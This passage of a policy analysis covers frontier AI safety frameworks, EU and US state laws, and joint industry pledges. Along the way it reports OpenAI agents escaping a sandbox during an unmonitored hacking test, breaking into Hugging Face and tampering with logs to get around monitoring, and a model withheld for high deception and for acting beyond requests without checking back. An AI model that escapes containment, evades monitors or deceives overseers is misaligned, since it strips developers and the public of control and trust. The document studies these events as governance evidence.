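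The framework also made testing more dangerous. OpenAI committed to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to find out what an attacker could get from it. This makes sense, because a model that refuses questions reveals little about its abilities. But this means the model is least restrained during a test, and the framework did not specifically require a monitor then. A monitor that only watches the agents and alerts staff would hardly have affected the scores.

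OpenAI's 2025 framework anticipated this kind of danger. It warns that a High model able to work for long periods without human direction might get past sandboxes or monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. An appendix suggests using an AI monitor to supervise agents' actions, but only as one of many possible safeguards, so OpenAI did not have to use it in every test during the almost 15 months before the break-in.

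High models had to meet security standards during development, including separate networks and isolated workloads. The agents defeated these controls, which supports the argument that the rule was adequate and OpenAI carried it out badly. But isolation can always fail, so a second layer of protection is useful. The framework recommended several layers of security but did not require them to include monitoring of the agents' reasoning.

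OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. This was an understandable way to save money on computing, but it depended on knowing which work was riskiest, and Pachocki says the company got that wrong. Any capability trigger has this weakness, because it can't take effect until someone recognises the capability.

An availability trigger would have avoided the problem. OpenAI could have promised that once its monitor worked on its main training runs, it would extend the monitor to every run with tools within, say, three months. Nobody would then have had to predict which model might escape. OpenAI would have had to monitor many harmless runs, but it accepted that extra burden anyway after the break-in.

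### The threshold or the accident

The first argument for the threshold is that OpenAI acted on it quickly. The company announced its finding the day after reaching it, paused some of the work on Astra, and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI singled out Astra because it had promised to test for a certain level of ability and to act when a model might have reached it. The break-in gave the company no direct reason to do so, since Astra had not been involved.

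On the other reading, the accident prompted most of the safety measures and the threshold added little. OpenAI had paused its reinforcement learning and begun to rebuild its research environment before reaching any conclusion about Astra. The broadest new rules cover Sol, to which the Critical threshold does not apply. By 7 August, the company had also spent more than three weeks since the break-in looking for weak points, and its staff had just seen what a swarm of agents could do. This probably helps explain how it could protect Astra in only 27 days. It may also have made the Safety Advisory Group quicker to say that it could not rule out the worst case.

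OpenAI insisted that the new measures were more than a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company would prefer this account because following a plan sounds better than learning from an accident, but the dates support part of it.

Without the break-in, OpenAI would probably still have delayed Astra, restricted the model's hacking abilities and strengthened its refusals, since it had done similar things for models it rated High. But it would have had to start the work on isolation and monitoring in August, and Sol-level models would probably have continued to run in some tests without a monitor. Without its framework, OpenAI would still have had to secure its research after the break-in, but it is less likely that the company would have publicly declared a model too dangerous to develop under its ordinary controls, weeks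 before a launch that would otherwise have gone ahead.

So the threshold probably led to more of the safeguards that protected the public from Astra, while the accident led to more of those that now protect outsiders from OpenAI's research. Protecting outsiders during development was supposed to be the special purpose of the Critical level, but that level took effect almost a month after a less dangerous model had shown why such safeguards were necessary.

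### What OpenAI changed after Astra

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when explaining how its practices fitted new laws. On 18 August it said it would revise the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The threshold was therefore triggered before the company had updated the rules meant to prepare for it.

*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported in late September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models after more reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. The new monitoring and stricter isolation had not restored enough confidence for the company to continue training without interruption.

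On 28 September, OpenAI published draft guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and regards a full safety case as a goal. It was still writing the framework that would make these practices official.

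卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the main steps:

- the training team argues that its training methods, isolation and monitoring make the run safe;
- someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team answers it;
- senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run;
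- the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time;
- OpenAI publishes the results of investigations into serious incidents.

These rules would apply to every frontier run, whatever the model can do, so they would cover a model whose abilities the company had underestimated. The veto would also be a real change, because the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company expected to keep revising the guidelines.

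On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back.

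OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 because of how the model tended to behave. A capability threshold doesn't explain the decision, since OpenAI had already released one Critical model. The 2025 framework mentions deception as evidence against a model's safety but sets no limit on it. After the break-in, however, OpenAI raised its standards for evidence of good behaviour and began requiring models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. The standard that GPT-6.1 failed was therefore probably newer than the framework, and had more to do with the accident than with the Critical level.

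OpenAI risked enough by withholding the model that the decision deserves to be taken seriously. Jackson points out that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no company should make such a choice alone, because a less cautious competitor could go ahead. OpenAI later proposed that developers agree on shared limits. It also intends to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so withholding the model gave the company time to correct the behaviour without abandoning the underlying work.

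By 18 November OpenAI had organised its safeguards into stages for research, internal use and release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that training now takes place without an internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. For research in general, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting any time somebody may need to decide whether to give the order.

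## Laws on frontier safeguards in Europe and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own safety frameworks, revised them when they saw fit, and judged their own compliance. A law can take away some of that freedom by requiring a company to adopt a safeguard, keep its own promises, or only disclose what it does. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to keep severe risks at an acceptable level, but largely lets them choose the safeguards. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027.

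### Europe's duty to reduce the risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, in which the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most severe dangers. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties in some other way. Meta declined to sign, saying the Code could harm innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

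A signatory must write a framework that sorts each major danger into measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. The developer describes the protections each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. This is very close to an if-then commitment, and the forecast requires the kind of advance planning that Karnofsky hoped promises would encourage. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the tiers a form of pre-commitment, because companies must decide which capabilities would be unacceptable before a launch is near.

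Under the Code, the developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities or attackers get past the safeguards. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

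The safeguards must be "appropriate" and able to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. The Code gives filters, refusal training and gradual release only as examples. It is more specific about theft, where signatories must adopt a list of security measures or achieve the same aims by other means. Europe therefore requires protection, but the developer defines the tiers and first judges whether the risk is acceptable. It must defend that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office before release, and give the office an unredacted copy of its framework.

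### "State of the art" as an availability trigger

According to the Code's opening principles, developers will often have to "adopt at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories must write a state-of-the-art framework and update it to keep it state of the art. Such wording can act as an availability trigger, because the duty tightens when a better safeguard appears, even if no model has become more dangerous.

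Suppose a strong filter needs a quarter of the computing power of the model it protects. A developer could argue that it is appropriate to use the filter only on its riskiest products. Once researchers show that a similar filter needs less than 1%, as Anthropic did in 2026, that argument no longer works. A framework that still relies on it is then out of date, even though the law has not changed.

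The weak point is timing. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The Code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and safeguards that have stopped working well. They do not include the arrival of a better safeguard. A developer could therefore leave a new method alone for most of a year:

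longest likely lag = up to 12 months until the next assessment + time to build and test

Developers can also dispute what counts as the state of the art. A method might qualify once one laboratory has published it, or only once several companies use it in real products. The passage on safety safeguards requires "appropriate" measures and doesn't repeat the stronger phrase "state of the art", so a reluctant company has some room to argue. A numerical trigger, such as a required detection rate and a maximum compute overhead, would be easier to enforce, but officials would have to guess in advance which kind of safeguard would succeed.

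Analysts also disagree about how much the Code demands beyond existing practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most of the measures it examined. Both can be right if most measures have a precedent somewhere but few companies follow them all. In that case, the wording should speed up lagging companies most. It gives the leading company little reason to hurry, because nobody else has shown that something better is possible.

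The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to interface (2025), a European think tank. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were four months old in early December 2026, and it is not established that the Commission had used them against any frontier developer by then. There is therefore no evidence yet of how it would interpret "state of the art" in a dispute.

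### California's SB 53

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law doesn't limit how high the thresholds may be or set a minimum strength for the safeguards, so a company can meet this requirement by committing to little and keeping those commitments. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers must explain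 "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

The other duties mainly concern disclosure. With each new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and the extent of outside testers' involvement. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

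The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the incident rule. Most critical incidents, as the law defines them, involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, partly because the law excludes the kind of test the company was running.

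The exclusion may be narrower than that. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and exempts only tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the agents' attempts to tamper with the logs might not be exempt. But a regulator would have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard to prove. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished.

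### Breaking a framework and weakening one

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework violates the law, but it may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It needs no approval, and the law sets no waiting period before the change takes effect. Had Anthropic's promise to pause been part of a framework under this law, the company could still have removed it by publishing the change and its reasons.

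| What the company does | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Must record the breach at its next assessment and plan how to prevent another |
| Weakens its framework | Publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Explains the change to the AI Office; the framework must remain state of the art |
| Releases a risky model without adequate safeguards | Lawful if its framework permits it | Not allowed |
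| Ignores a better safeguard | Lawful if its framework permits it | May have to update its framework |

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its framework came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from taking harmful actions itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

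OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that tests and expert judgement suggested it could not. The company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It had explained its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original text was clear. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

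The duty to comply restricts a company very little if the company can settle the meaning of an unclear promise on the day it releases the model. The disputed passage also mattered in practice. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in which no monitor was running. The escape involved different models, but an early ruling on what that passage required might have led OpenAI to extend its monitoring sooner.

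### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check whether a monitor that the framework promises is running on all the models it should cover,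 but could do nothing about a safeguard that the framework never promised. The check would help with deployment lag, because a company can easily announce a safeguard that it has only partly installed.

### Grades for the frameworks

The value of a law that makes companies keep their promises depends on what they have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For example, a company should state in its framework how much risk it will accept. It should then make measurable if-then commitments, so that when a measure of danger passes one threshold, a measure of protection must reach another.

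Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. Each criterion earned between 0 and 100%, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Criteria had different weights, but the four areas counted equally. Anthropic's overall score, for instance, is

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

That was the highest. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing passage on every criterion:

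| Area | Median | Best company | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The scores look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately measured a young industry against standards that other industries took decades to develop. They also graded written frameworks rather than behaviour, so a company with good safeguards but a short framework does badly, while one that promises a lot but delivers little does well. A threshold could earn points even if the company had set it too high to be useful. The researchers work for SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

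Even so, the study identifies a serious problem for SB 53. Most frameworks leave the most important decisions, such as whether to pause, to the company's discretion. A company that has written that it "may consider" pausing can carry on without breaking its word, so a prosecutor has nothing to enforce. Several frameworks also measure risk against what competitors do, so standards could fall across the industry without any company violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account.

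The results are more encouraging for the EU's approach. A developer could score three times the median by combining passages that at least one company has already accepted. A regulator that took "state of the art" seriously could ask for roughly this. The study can't show how much the Code has already had this effect, because companies may have given the AI Office more than they publish.

### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

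If a state can fine a company for breaking a promise, the company has a reason to promise less. Some evidence suggests that this happens. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead, because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic seems to have promised less in the document meant for legal compliance. Two months after publishing the framework, it also removed its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

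Other cases don't fit so well. xAI dropped its draft framework's specific capability thresholds from the final version in August 2025, a month before SB 53 became law. By then its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, which is a simpler explanation for the change. Karnofsky began pushing to change Anthropic's policy in February 2025, citing ambiguous tests and impossible targets. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Companies probably worry more about a public finding that they broke the law, or about private lawsuits that could follow.

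SB 53 limits the retreat somewhat, because a large developer must have a framework and publicly explain each important change to it. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The objection applies much less to the EU's rules. A signatory that promises less still has to show that its risks are acceptable, and a company that refuses to sign remains subject to the Act. If lawmakers want to make promises binding without leading companies to promise less, they probably have to set part of the content themselves.

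### Whether law is too slow

SB 53 took effect almost a year after it was introduced. Seven months later, its incident rule apparently failed to cover the most serious loss of control so far. Illinois's audits will begin about a year and a half after the governor signed the bill. OpenAI, by comparison, extended its monitoring within weeks of the break-in.

Thresholds based on computing power can also become outdated, covering too many models or too few. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Regulators would then have to divide their attention among many models far from the frontier. Under California's higher threshold, a leading model might escape the law entirely if more efficient training brings it below 10^26 operations. The state's Department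 of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature still has to act on them.

Moving early is also risky, since lawmakers may write a poor rule into law before anyone understands the problem. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), presents the law as a response to this dilemma. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence, which the state uses to check the safeguards and write better rules later. Companies can change their safeguards quickly without waiting for the legislature, but they can also choose weak ones, so the law provides more flexibility and less protection until better rules are written.

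The EU's wording could avoid this trade-off, but only if someone at the AI Office knows what the state of the art is. The drafters doubted this, writing in 2025 that the office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. AI changes a lot in two years, so most of the tightening would have to come from how the office interprets the existing text.

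### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A company may also be sued over harm that no framework or safety law clearly covers. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

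Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also accuses OpenAI of violating its internal policies and misleading the public about its monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

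The fixed penalties may be minor. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. But the other remedies are a greater threat to OpenAI. They include giving up profits from the practices in question and changing those practices under a court order.

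The suit came 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so it cannot have caused the safeguards the company adopted in August. The prospect of a suit may have added to the pressure to act, but the damage to OpenAI's reputation and its own alarm would explain the speed just as well. Liability could matter more to other companies, which now know that an escape during a test may lead to a lawsuit.

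This kind of pressure has an advantage over capability triggers because it doesn't depend on a company recognising in advance how capable its model is. A court can ask whether OpenAI acted reasonably in leaving its monitors off during the test, whatever its framework required. The nuisance claim also doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, so a company could not avoid such a claim by promising less.

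The claim that OpenAI misled people gives companies a different incentive, since a company that says little about its safeguards has fewer statements to defend. Fear of lawsuits could also make companies less willing to report their failures. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. Bonta's office says that the company still refuses to provide details of all of them. If Bonta wins, the court could order OpenAI to put specific safeguards on its research by specific dates, which SB 53 does not require.

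## Joint pledges by competing AI developers

If a safeguard slows a model or blocks some paying customers, those customers can switch to a company that hasn't installed it. A developer may therefore leave a finished safeguard unused even though it would gladly adopt it if everyone else did. A fine or court order can change one developer's behavior without changing its competitors'. Joint pledges can address this by letting each company promise to act on the understanding that the others will too.

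### A two-company example

Suppose that two developers, A and B, sell similar models, and that a filter against weapons advice is ready for either to use. The numbers here are invented:

- each company that installs the filter makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 3 to both companies, since a disaster would hurt the whole industry;
- the filter costs the company that installs it 4, mostly in computing power and engineers' time;
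- if only one company has the filter, customers worth 2 move to the other.

| | B installs the filter | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A installs the filter | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| A does not | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

When both install it, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, which both companies would prefer to the 0 they get when neither does. But if B installs the filter, A does better without it (5 instead of 2), and if B doesn't, A still does better without it (0 instead of −3). B is in the same position, so neither installs it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

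Now suppose each company promises to use the filter as long as the other does, and each can see immediately what the other is doing. Signing is safe, because if B refuses, A does nothing and gets 0 as before. Once both have signed and installed the filter, neither gains by cheating, because if A removes its filter, B removes its own and A's payoff falls from 2 to 0. The companies still need a common starting date, since otherwise each could wait for the other to go first.

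In reality, companies can't see into each other's systems. Let p be the probability that a check catches a cheat before it has gained anything. If the check succeeds, the other company drops its filter and the cheat gets 0. If it fails, the cheat gets 5:

average payoff from cheating = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 5

Suppose each of two companies gains 2 by keeping the pledge, 5 by cheating undetected, and nothing by cheating and getting caught. The pledge then holds only if checks catch more than 60% of cheating. If they catch half, cheating gains a company 2.5 on average, and the pledge fails even if both companies signed in good faith. With a fine of 5 for getting caught, catching just over 30% of cheating is enough.

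False alarms weaken the pledge. If the checks wrongly end the pledge between two honest developers one time in five, honesty is worth only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and without a fine the checks then have to catch more than 68% of cheats. A company outside the pledge can also ruin it. If a third developer takes customers worth 2 from each signatory, each signatory that keeps its word gets 3 + 3 − 4 − 2 = 0, no more than it had without a pledge.

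If the filter costs less than 1, each company does better by installing it whatever the other does, so they don't need a pledge. A pledge therefore matters most for safeguards that are expensive enough to lose a company business but still worth having if everyone adopts them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release with outside help, protect unreleased model weights, mark AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. These were standing promises, with no deadline and no capability threshold that would trigger them.

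Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories against detailed criteria for each commitment, using only the companies' public disclosures. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

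A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures private, so the true record on weights is probably better than 17%. But competitors and customers can't see those private measures either. Anyone can look for a mark on an AI-generated image, but only insiders know how many employees can copy the weights. We would expect this pattern if companies kept the promises that others can check and neglected the rest. Weight security is also much more expensive, which would produce the same pattern even if outsiders could verify every promise.

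The study measures how far companies kept the pledge, so it can't show how much of what they did was because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic were already having outsiders test their models before they signed in July 2023. There is also no good comparison group, because nearly all the leading American developers signed.

### The Seoul commitments and the February 2025 deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In the framework, the company would define when a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

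At least ten of the twenty signatories had a finished framework out by the deadline:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed;
- Naver and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024;
- Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published theirs in early February 2025.

xAI had only a draft ready for the summit and finished its framework that August. NVIDIA brings the total to the twelve in METR's count. METR also lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. Both still had none in June 2026, 16 months late, and the pledge provided no penalty.

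The five frameworks published just before the summit are some of the better evidence that a joint pledge can speed up the adoption of safety measures. The EU's duties on the most capable models did not apply until August 2025, so they don't explain why five companies in three countries finished within days of each other. The pledge had a fixed deadline, and anyone could see whether a company had met it.

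However, the companies met the deadline by publishing documents, and a company can publish a framework with little in it, as the low grades from Stelling and colleagues suggest. The much harder promise, to stop if the safeguards were inadequate, had no date, and each company decided for itself what was intolerable. Anthropic had also signed that promise but removed the pause from its own policy in 2026.

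### Clauses about rivals

Several developers have written their competitors' behaviour into their own frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, deals with the case in which another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

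- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to support this.

Anthropic's second policy had a similar exception, and Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks have developers judge risk partly by what competitors do. Anthropic currently promises to delay a very capable model if the company has a clear lead, which is when it would lose the fewest customers by delaying.

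There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If a careless company already gives dangerous advice to anyone who wants it, a careful company's filter prevents much less harm, yet the careful company still pays for the filter and loses customers. Those customers may well move to the careless company, so more people would use the less safe model. A company may also be more willing to make a strong promise if it knows it won't be the only one keeping it. A promise without exceptions gives no protection once the company deletes it.

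The case against letting developers relax their safeguards in response to competitors is that the least careful developer can end up setting the standard. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a new competitor released an equally dangerous model with safeguards rated 1, OpenAI could drop to 2 and still be "more protective". The rule against increasing overall risk should prevent this, but removing a safeguard may appear to add little risk once the competitor's release has already raised it, and OpenAI itself judges how much is added.

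OpenAI's conditions prevent one kind of race to the bottom. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. The conditions also require a company to publicly admit weakening its safeguards, which resembles what METR wanted from an escape clause in 2023.

But another passage about competitors in the framework lacks these conditions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. A competitor's carelessness could therefore lead the group to judge weak safeguards sufficient in the first place, and OpenAI would then have no adjustment to make or announce.

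The clause on adjusting safeguards also lets OpenAI do less if a competitor does less, without committing it to do more if a competitor does more. In the two-company example, the promise holds because each company also installs the filter when the other does. A developer could add a similar commitment by promising, for instance, that once two competitors have a new kind of filter running on their products, it will have an equally strong one within six months. This availability trigger would be hard to dispute, because the competitors would already have shown that the filter works at a price a business can afford.

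### The White House Joint Commitment of September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and other incidents that summer led to a new round of pledges. In late September the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met President Trump and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to an independent board-level committee that would review reports on the controls.

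The new pledge is closer to what was needed after the summer's events than the 2023 commitments were. OpenAI's agents had escaped during a test that ran without a monitor, and a company that keeps the pledge properly should notice when a monitor is missing. The signatories also agreed to let others check their work, which matters more in a joint pledge than in a private policy.

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding" and still opposed federal legislation. He also said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, which is roughly the problem p represents in the example. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start.

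The deadlines came later, on 3 December, when the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed that internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators should be in place by 31 December, and internal controls and the review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a news report calling the underlying accord nonbinding. Without a known penalty, the two descriptions may mean the same thing in practice.

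Now that the Joint Commitment has dates, it no longer matters who goes first. But the first deadline was only 28 days away, so the companies must either have started in September or have agreed to something they could arrange quickly. Anthropic had already begun working with outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate the break-in at its offices. Meta and xAI would be a better test of the pledge because they have disclosed less about their safeguards. However, a company could meet a deadline for an evaluation partnership by signing a contract that lets the evaluators see very little.

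### Amodei's plan to slow down together

Two weeks before the White House meeting, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up, and that commercial competition makes those risks more acute. He later summarised the plan in three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

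Embedded evaluators would make cheating much easier to detect, because with an employee's access they could check which systems have a monitor instead of trusting the company's published reports. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. The last step concerns developers that no American pledge or law would bind, and that could take customers from developers that are bound.

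*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, both responded favourably to the proposal, which would slow their companies down. This is weak evidence of what either would do, because agreeing that everyone should slow down requires nothing of a company until someone sets a pace.

Karpf thinks the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, however sincere Amodei may be. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, but an evaluator invited by a company has no such power. The two-company example supports Karpf to a degree, since a fine halved the detection rate the pledge needed. But it also shows that detection can work without a fine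 if the other company reacts to what the evaluator finds. This requires evaluators to be free to tell competitors, or at least the public, that a company has broken its pledge.

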